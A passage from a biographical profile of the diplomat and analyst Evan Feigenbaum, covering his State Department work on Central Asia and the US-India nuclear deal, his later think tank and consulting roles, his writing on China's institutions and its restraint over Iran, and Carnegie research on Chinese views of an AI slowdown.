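Zoellick left in July 2006. Feigenbaum had asked him for help getting promoted to a job managing staff and running real operations, and expected something in East Asia. Christopher Hill, who now headed the East Asia bureau, preferred other people. Zoellick and Rice instead offered Feigenbaum a job covering Central Asia, in a bureau Rice had just formed by combining South Asia with Central Asia, previously under the European bureau. Feigenbaum spoke no Russian and thinks he was the first person in the job without a background in Russian affairs. He has heard that his new boss, Richard Boucher, did not want him at first either.

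His largest negotiation was with Kazakhstan, which wanted to chair the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Part of the OSCE's work is judging whether elections are democratic, and Kazakhstan had never held one that met its standards. Human rights officials opposed the bid, while Rumsfeld and Cheney considered Kazakhstan too important to refuse. Feigenbaum's task was to get something in return for American support. In the Madrid Commitments of 2007, Kazakhstan promised democratic and human rights reforms at home and agreed not to interfere with the OSCE's election monitoring. The two sides were still negotiating the text right up until the Kazakh foreign minister read it out. Kazakhstan got the chairmanship for 2010, but the United States had less leverage to make it keep its promises after giving its support.

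Turkmenistan's dictator, Saparmurat Niyazov, died in December 2006. Boucher took a handwritten note from Rice to the funeral, saying that she hoped for a new start in relations. Feigenbaum visited in January 2007 and again in June, when he met the new leader, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov, and agreed on a series of American visits to explore cooperation on energy, defence, trade, aid and human rights. The Carnegie Endowment's biography says that he negotiated agreements with both countries, but the one with Turkmenistan was mainly an agreement to hold further talks.

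The U.S. Department of State's archive page *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* (2007) supports the dates. It lists him at a press conference in Ashgabat, the Turkmen capital, on 26 June 2007. On 17 September he gave a speech in Washington called "Turning the Page".

Feigenbaum says staff at the National Security Council wanted Turkmenistan to meet conditions before he could make the trip. He refused and told them to have Stephen Hadley, by then the national security adviser, take it up with Rice if they objected. He knew Hadley would not. He says this would not have worked under Powell. It is probably the clearest case of his old connection to Rice helping him in office.

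He also tried to repair relations with Uzbekistan, which had expelled American forces from an air base after its government carried out a massacre in Andijan in 2005. In *Remarks to the Press* in Dushanbe in April 2007, Feigenbaum (2007) said he had recently held long talks in Tashkent with Uzbek officials, including the defence minister. Losing that base made the remaining one, at Manas in Kyrgyzstan, more valuable, and the Kyrgyz government kept threatening to close it.

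### The speech on the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

Those bases are the background to a speech he gave at the Nixon Center, a Washington think tank, about the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded this regional group in 2001. In the oral history, he says he gave the speech in 2006, and that the SCO had drawn Washington's attention in 2005 by calling for a timeline to end the coalition's presence in Afghanistan.

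He has both points wrong. The U.S. Department of State archive dates the speech to 6 September 2007. Feigenbaum gave the year as 2007 in a blog post for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Speaking of the SCO* (2011), so the wrong date is a slip of memory.

By 2011 Feigenbaum was mistakenly writing that the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) had wanted the coalition out of Afghanistan. In the SCO's *Declaration by the Heads of the Member States* (2005), the leaders asked the coalition to set a deadline for its forces and bases "in the territory of the SCO member states". Afghanistan was not a member, and the leaders said in the same document that they supported the operation there. RFE/RL (2005) reported the декlaration that day as a call about bases in Central Asia. Feigenbaum seems to have had this right in 2007, when he described a timeline for reducing the American presence in the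 region, according to *The SCO and the Future of Central Asia*, The National Interest's report of his talk. Losing the bases would have made the war in Afghanistan harder to fight, but his later version makes the SCO sound much more hostile than its leaders had been.

In the speech, Feigenbaum was fairly relaxed about the SCO. He told the audience to separate what the group said from what it did, since most of its achievements were deals between pairs of members. It had just held a large military exercise, but he doubted that an exercise could produce lasting cooperation, and he rejected comparisons with the Warsaw Pact. He said the Central Asian states had their own interests and had become skilled at playing the great powers off against each other. His worries included the 2005 declaration and Iran's observer status. When asked whether the United States wanted to join, he said it did not.

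This work was part of an effort to link Central Asia to its southern neighbours by road and power line, partly to help Afghanistan. Feigenbaum (2020) wrote in *Evolving U.S. Policy Toward Central and South Asia* that the United States "actively shaped the future of Eurasia" before China had its Belt and Road Initiative. The administration did have the idea early, but it had more difficulty getting others to join. In 2007 it wanted to form a group with Japan and the European Union to back an Asian Development Bank programme in the region, but the Europeans refused, as he recounted in the CFR post.

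### India and the nuclear agreement

Nicholas Burns, the under secretary who supervised the Kazakhstan talks, liked how Feigenbaum had handled them and asked why he was not working on India. Boucher agreed to move him. Feigenbaum's biographies date the change to 2007, but on 20 November that year he was still in Astana, speaking for the department on Kazakhstan. By March 2008 someone else was acting in the Central Asia job and he was giving interviews about India, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Bureau of South and Central Asian Affairs Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews 2008* (2008). He also covered Nepal, Sri Lanka, Bhutan and the Maldives.

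The big project was the civil nuclear initiative. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had launched it in July 2005, according to *Forging Trust with India* by Mulford (2024), who was then the US ambassador to India. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise never to build nuclear weapons and in return can get civilian nuclear technology. India never signed the treaty, and it tested weapons in 1998, so American law and international export rules shut it out of most nuclear trade. Under the initiative, India would keep its weapons but separate its civilian nuclear plants from its weapons programme and let international inspectors into the civilian ones. Other countries could then sell it reactors and fuel.

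That last part was the main objection. India would get the benefits of the treaty without giving up nuclear weapons, which was unfair to countries that had given them up and might encourage others to hold out for a similar deal. Warburg (2012) says that the United States made these concessions expressly to gain a new strategic relationship with India, and quotes a journalist who called them "a repudiation of three decades of U.S. policy".

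The administration replied that the agreement would bring India closer to the nonproliferation rules. Gregory Schulte, the US ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave a talk in July 2008 titled "Moving India Towards the Nonproliferation Mainstream". The administration's case was that India was not going to disarm in any case, and that inspecting some of its plants was better than inspecting almost none. Energy was another argument for the agreement. The Indian official M. K. Narayanan recalled at a Hoover Institution event that Singh had asked Bush for help getting around the embargoes because India had "a problem with energy".

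The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because inspections at civilian plants do not limit the weapons programme, and imported fuel could free India's own uranium for bombs. The stronger, strategic argument for the agreement was that a closer partnership with India was worth some damage to the treaty. Feigenbaum says that China's rise was "in the rearview mirror" of the administration's India policy from the beginning.

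The United States and India had finished negotiating their bilateral agreement in July 2007. The remaining steps could not go ahead until India's government survived a confidence vote in July 2008, when Bush had only six months left in office. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Feigenbaum co-chaired the team that coordinated these steps from July to October that year.

The team started with the IAEA's board, which approved the inspection agreement with India on 1 August. It then turned to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that set common rules for nuclear exports. The group had to exempt India from its ban on selling to countries without full inspections, and since it works by consensus, any one member could have blocked the exemption. It agreed in early September. The team turned to Congress last. The State Department testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 18 September,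 and on 8 October Bush signed the law that approved the US-India agreement. Rice and her Indian counterpart, Pranab Mukherjee, signed the agreement two days later.

Little is public about what Feigenbaum did from day to day in those months. He told his interviewers that he was "very involved in the endgame", and noted that Zelikow's oral history mentions him in passing. The department also had him explain the result to the press. He gave Bloomberg an interview about the agreement on 3 October and briefed Indian journalists on the future of the relationship two weeks later.

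## What has he done since leaving government?

Feigenbaum left the State Department in 2009, when the Bush administration ended, and his biographies list no government post since. He has worked at think tanks, where he publishes under his own name, and at advisory firms, which mostly keep their advice to clients private. As a result, much more of his think tank work is public.

### The Council on Foreign Relations

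He went first to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank and membership organisation that publishes *Foreign Affairs* magazine. As senior fellow for East, Central and South Asia, he covered the same three regions as he had in government.

His main work there was *The United States in the New Asia* (Feigenbaum and Manning 2009), a report written with Robert Manning, another Asia specialist. They argued that Washington had mostly watched for more than a decade while Asian governments set up one regional group after another. American policy still followed a "hub and spokes" model, centered on U.S. alliances with individual countries, which they thought left regional groups at the margins. They thought that if the United States stayed out of these groups, it would lose influence and its companies would become less competitive.

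They advised the Obama administration to attend Asian meetings reliably, push for freer trade, and focus on subjects where cooperation was possible rather than on intractable security disputes. Their boldest suggestion was that the United States should accept some Asian groups that excluded it, as it accepts the European Union. The comparison is imperfect, because most EU members are American allies, while any large Asian group would probably include China.

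Feigenbaum still held this view in his 2025 interview with Pacific Polarity. He said American leadership in Asia used to rest on keeping the peace and on economic power, since the United States bought Asia's exports and wrote many of the rules for trade. He thinks the security role largely survives because most countries fear China. But American trade, though growing with every country in the region, makes up a shrinking share of their total trade. He worries that Americans will provide military force and little else, becoming "the Hessians of Asia", after the German troops Britain hired to fight in the American Revolution.

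He also quoted Richard Armitage, a deputy secretary of state under Powell, who said that to get China policy right you need to get Asia policy right. Feigenbaum thinks administrations of both parties have reversed this and now base their Asia policy on competition with China. He expects this approach to be unappealing to most Asian governments, which want growth and jobs and cannot risk breaking with China.

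### Eurasia Group

Feigenbaum joined Eurasia Group on 1 June 2010 to run its Asia practice from Washington, and remained at CFR as an unpaid or part-time adjunct fellow. Eurasia Group's announcement, *Evan A. Feigenbaum, Former Deputy Assistant Secretary of State*, gives the day but not the year, which comes from Wikipedia.

A political risk consultancy sells judgements about how politics will affect business. A company planning a factory abroad wants to know whether the rules there might change, for example because an election brings in a government that dislikes foreign owners or a border dispute leads to sanctions. Eurasia Group, founded in 1998, employs social scientists to follow these questions and advise companies and investors. Some firms also do more hands-on work. David Sloan, the next head of the Asia practice, had previously helped clients enter new markets, vet possible partners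 and settle commercial disputes, according to Eurasia Group (2012).

Feigenbaum's advice to clients is not public, so it is hard to judge how good he was at this. He kept publishing, though. In an article for *The Washington Quarterly*, Feigenbaum (2011) described how Asian economies were reconnecting with each other. Singapore, for instance, had become the second-largest source of foreign direct investment in India over the previous decade, behind only Mauritius, which ranked first because investors used it to avoid tax.

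Sloan took over on 31 January 2012, so Feigenbaum spent less than two years in the job.

### The Paulson Institute and MacroPolo

Feigenbaum next worked for Henry Paulson, a former head of Goldman Sachs and Bush's last treasury secretary. In June 2011, Paulson founded the Paulson Institute, an independent centre at the University of Chicago with a special emphasis on relations between the United States and China. The Paulson Institute (2011) announced that it would begin with clean energy and the environment, and with job-creating investment between the two countries.

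Feigenbaum was its first executive director. He held that post by July 2012, when he also became a nonresident senior associate at the Carnegie Endowment, according to its *Evan A. Feigenbaum Joins Carnegie's Asia Program* (2012). He later became vice chairman, and Cynthia Zeltwanger, a former finance executive, took over as executive director to manage daily operations.

In June 2017 he announced the launch of MacroPolo, a website from the institute's in-house think tank that covered the Chinese economy. In his letter, MacroPolo (2017), he promised research more careful than punditry and easier to use than an academic paper. One of the site's first products, ReformPedia, tracked the economic reforms the Chinese Communist Party promised at a meeting in 2013. Readers could follow each reform on a timeline, look up the original policy documents, and read monthly assessments of whether the reforms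 were working as intended.

Another product, the FDI Gateway, was meant to connect Chinese investors with American states. (FDI is foreign direct investment, such as buying a company or building a factory abroad.) Chinese firms could compare labour conditions and business costs in states such as Illinois and Wisconsin, while Americans could search a database of Chinese companies that had passed basic vetting. This fitted the institute's founding aims, but the timing was bad, because within a year the Trump administration accused China of "predatory economics" in its National Defense Strategy.

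Accounts differ on who founded MacroPolo. Carnegie calls Feigenbaum a co-founder, while MacroPolo's *Damien Ma* calls Ma, its managing director, "the founder". Feigenbaum signed the launch letter and listed Ma among the team, so both were there at the start. But Feigenbaum left after about a year and a half, and Gavekal's *Damien Ma* credits Ma with leading MacroPolo from 2017 to 2025, so Ma is probably responsible for most of what it became.

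MacroPolo closed in 2025. The only reason given in its farewell notice, on the archived site, is that the Paulson Institute was widening its scope and wanted its research to support its own programmes.

### A "stronger offense" against China's new institutions

While at the Paulson Institute, Feigenbaum published his best-known argument about how the United States should respond to China's new institutions. He was responding to the case of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China proposed in 2013 to finance railways, power plants and other projects. The Obama administration refused to join and quietly urged its allies to stay out too. It argued that the bank might lend without proper environmental and anticorruption standards, and some officials suspected that China wanted to build a rival world order. The campaign failed, and by mid-2016 Britain, Germany, Australia and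 South Korea had signed up, though Japan had not.

Feigenbaum (2016), in *China and the World*, blamed this on a misreading of China, which he considered disruptive but not revolutionary. Mao's China had opposed nearly every major international institution and backed violent revolutions "from Bolivia to Borneo". By 2016, China belonged to almost all of these institutions and was pressing for more power inside them. He called China a "reluctant stakeholder", adapting Zoellick's phrase.

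Feigenbaum called China's support for new banks "portfolio diversification", comparable to an investor holding several kinds of asset. In his view, new institutions gave China an alternative if the Western-led ones worked against it, and made its demands for reform more credible because it could threaten to go elsewhere. They also met a need. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) estimated that Asia needed nearly $1 trillion a year for infrastructure up to 2020, of which governments could supply only about 60%. China remained the ADB's third-largest funder, which suggests that it wasn't trying to destroy the bank.

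The United States therefore started a dispute it was almost certain to lose, in a field where it had nothing better to offer. Feigenbaum wanted it to apply pressure only on matters of vital interest, such as the South China Sea, and otherwise to compete. He recommended joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, negotiating investment treaties with China and India, and getting American companies into Asian infrastructure. He also thought Washington should demand more in return for concessions. For example, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) could have added the yuan to its basket of reserve currencies in stages, each tied to a reform of China's capital markets.

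This was sensible advice, but its most important part was no longer feasible because Donald Trump, who opposed the TPP, had just won the presidency. Feigenbaum admitted that this kind of economic policy was likely to fade. His fallback was to rely more on allies such as Japan.

Feigenbaum also predicted in the essay that if America did not write Asia's trade rules, the other Asian countries would write them together, whereas President Obama had warned that China would. The prediction came true after Trump withdrew from the TPP, when the remaining eleven members completed the agreement with neither the United States nor China as a party.

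The new administration took almost the opposite view of China, describing it in official strategies as the chief promoter of alternatives to the existing order. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin warned countries that Chinese loans could trap them in debt. *What to Make of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, published in *The Asan Forum* while the bank was still a proposal, had made a more measured case against trusting it. The article accepted that the AIIB could not change the world alone, but placed it within a wider Chinese strategy for leadership in Asia and beyond.

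Feigenbaum (2018) answered the administration in *Reluctant Stakeholder*, sixteen months after his essay. He pointed out that the AIIB had co-financed projects with the World Bank and the other main development banks, and had copied many of their practices. He also thought it strange for the United States to defend existing rules while abandoning regional trade deals and pressing its allies for bilateral ones. He advised it to compete with China's offers instead of "whining" about them, since smaller countries would not refuse Chinese money just because Americans told them to.

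The co-financing is good evidence that China was not trying to wreck the existing banks. It is weaker evidence against the *Asan Forum* argument, because a bank can work well with the World Bank and still increase China's influence, especially if China holds a veto in it. Feigenbaum would probably agree, since his theory is that China wanted leverage. He also conceded that Mnuchin was right about the secrecy of Chinese lending. So he and his critics disagreed less about whether China was gaining influence than about how dangerous that was and what to do about it.

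He also tried to show that American pressure on China could work. He wrote that after pressure from Washington, China coordinated its first aid pledges for Iraq with other donors, which it had not done for Afghanistan, and took part in forgiving Iraqi debt. This provides a result for one of the tests he left open in his oral history, though the order of events does not prove that the pressure caused the change. Another of his examples is less reliable because it relies on his mistaken account of the SCO's 2005 declaration.

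### Vice president at Carnegie

On 7 January 2019 Carnegie announced that Feigenbaum would become vice president for studies. He succeeded Douglas Paal, who had built up Carnegie's Asia Program over the previous decade and had welcomed Feigenbaum as a nonresident associate in 2012. Paal stayed on as a distinguished fellow.

Carnegie's president at the time was William Burns, a career diplomat. In the Carnegie Endowment's announcement (2019), Feigenbaum called their time together at the State Department one of the highlights of his career. William Burns had succeeded Nicholas Burns (no relation) as under secretary for political affairs in 2008, which would have made him one of Feigenbaum's superiors during the final months of the India nuclear agreement.

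As a vice president for studies, Feigenbaum does research himself and oversees Carnegie's work on East and South Asia, which in 2019 included centres in Beijing and New Delhi. By May 2024 he oversaw centres in both Beijing and Singapore, according to WWSG. Carnegie's 2026 biography still lists Singapore but omits Beijing without explanation.

Alongside this position, he was the Schlesinger professor at the Miller Center during the 2019–20 academic year, a visiting post for people with distinguished careers in public service. The Miller Center's *Center appoints Evan A. Feigenbaum as next Schlesinger Distinguished Professor* describes fairly light duties, such as joining conferences and meeting students and faculty across the University of Virginia. He is still a practitioner senior fellow there.

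While he was vice president at Carnegie, he was also a senior adviser to Macro Advisory Partners, according to the London firm's website. The firm helps companies plan for political and economic change. For one European manufacturer with operations in China, it worked through scenarios in which the American and Chinese economies become less integrated. Its other senior advisers included Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence.

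The role seems to have ended, since Carnegie's 2026 biography lists it among his past jobs, but the evidence is weak because the same sentence mixes jobs from several periods. Advising companies on China while directing research on China creates a possible conflict of interest. The arrangement is common at think tanks, and nothing in his published work suggests that he changed a conclusion to suit a client.

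### Iran, Central Asia and China's partnerships

Feigenbaum returned to the idea of portfolio diversification in 2026 to explain why China had not defended Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran, and American forces had earlier seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. China had close ties with Iran and Venezuela but did not fight for either. Nicholas Burns, Feigenbaum's former boss and President Biden's ambassador to Beijing, concluded that China was "a feckless friend for its authoritarian allies".

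Feigenbaum (2026) replied in *Beijing Doesn't Think Like Washington* that China had never promised to fight for Iran or Venezuela. American alliances, such as the one with Japan, come with security commitments, but China's partnerships with those two countries did not. He argued that Burns and others assumed China would act as the United States would in its place, and then counted it as a failure when China did not.

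He gave two reasons for China's restraint. Its main security interests are in East Asia, and a war in the Middle East would draw forces and attention away from there. It also avoids committing itself to one side. China is the largest trading partner of more than 120 countries, and taking Iran's side in a war could have damaged its productive relations with Iran's rivals, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He added that China does the same even in neighboring Myanmar, where it has much more at stake than in Iran. It has dealt with the junta, then with Aung San Suu Kyi, then with the junta again.

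The comparison with Myanmar makes it harder to argue that China stayed out of Iran only because Iran was too far away. But staying out may still have hurt China, whatever its reasons. Miles Yu, a former adviser to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, writes for the Hudson Institute that China had built its Middle East strategy around Iran, that the strategy has collapsed, and that the consequences for Beijing are severe. *The Eerily Familiar Game Behind China's Silence On Iran*, an opinion piece for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, argues that governments that hoped China would protect them from the United States have now seen that it may not.

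Feigenbaum has a good answer to Yu. If China had divided its interests among many countries, Iran could hardly have been the keystone. Responsible Statecraft's *'Axis of cope'* supports him, noting that China's trade and investment with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates mattered far more than its ties with Iran. Feigenbaum's essay answers the point about credibility less well. Even a deliberate policy can hurt a country later if potential partners decide that its friendship is worth less than they thought.

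Yun Sun offers a rival explanation in Foreign Affairs' *Why China Won't Help Iran*, arguing that Beijing has lost faith in Iran as a regional power since Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Chinese observers had found Iran's responses to earlier attacks weak, according to Hvylya's summary of her article, and Chinese internet users mocked them as "performative retaliation".

Both explanations could be true, but they differ on what China might do for a stronger partner. If Feigenbaum is right, China would probably have stayed out of the war however well Iran had fought. On Sun's account, a more capable Iran might have received more help, though perhaps still not troops. China's behaviour in Myanmar supports Feigenbaum's explanation, but it is only one case.

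He then published *In Its Iran War Debate, Washington Has Lost the Plot in Asia* in April 2026, complaining that Americans were ignoring the war's political and social costs in Asia. He has made the same complaint since 2009, that Washington pays too little attention to what Asians want.

In September, as leaders met in Kyrgyzstan for an SCO summit, Feigenbaum returned to the subject of Central Asia. In *Is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Performance Art or Meaningful Collaboration?* (2026), he rejected the popular story that China was only now pushing Russia out of the region. China was already involved in Turkmenistan's gas industry nearly twenty years earlier, when he handled U.S. relations with Turkmenistan. Chinese companies had since expanded beyond oil, gas and mining into renewable energy and digital technology, and had begun training local workers instead of bringing in Chinese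 ones.

He was less sure how much Central Asians would gain from this. He warned that Kazakhstan's people would benefit little if Chinese goods simply crossed the country by rail, and he wanted the region's governments to push for more production in their own countries. He was still sceptical of the SCO, which includes rivals such as India and Pakistan. He saw more progress in cooperation among the Central Asian states themselves.

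### Carnegie's research on Chinese AI policy

The Asia Program also runs the China AI Initiative, which studies China's AI industry and policy using Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Matt Sheehan, one of the initiative's researchers, was on MacroPolo's original team with Feigenbaum.

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, November 2026) examined how people in China had responded to American calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had made such a call in September and had also argued for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, so that American companies could keep their lead while they slowed down. China's foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had ruled out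 any cooperation on AI safety.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that this went too far. Official criticism focused mostly on how Amodei had portrayed China, with little about slowing down itself. In the technology and policy community outside government, they found more scepticism than outright rejection. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Some influential figures in Chinese AI policy told the researchers that they were increasingly worried about the risks and interested in slowing down as one possible response.

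Those conversations are the most interesting evidence and the hardest to check. People may speak more freely in private, but they may also tell American researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Policy advisers do not set China's policy, so their interest shows that there may be something to discuss, but not that Beijing would agree to it.
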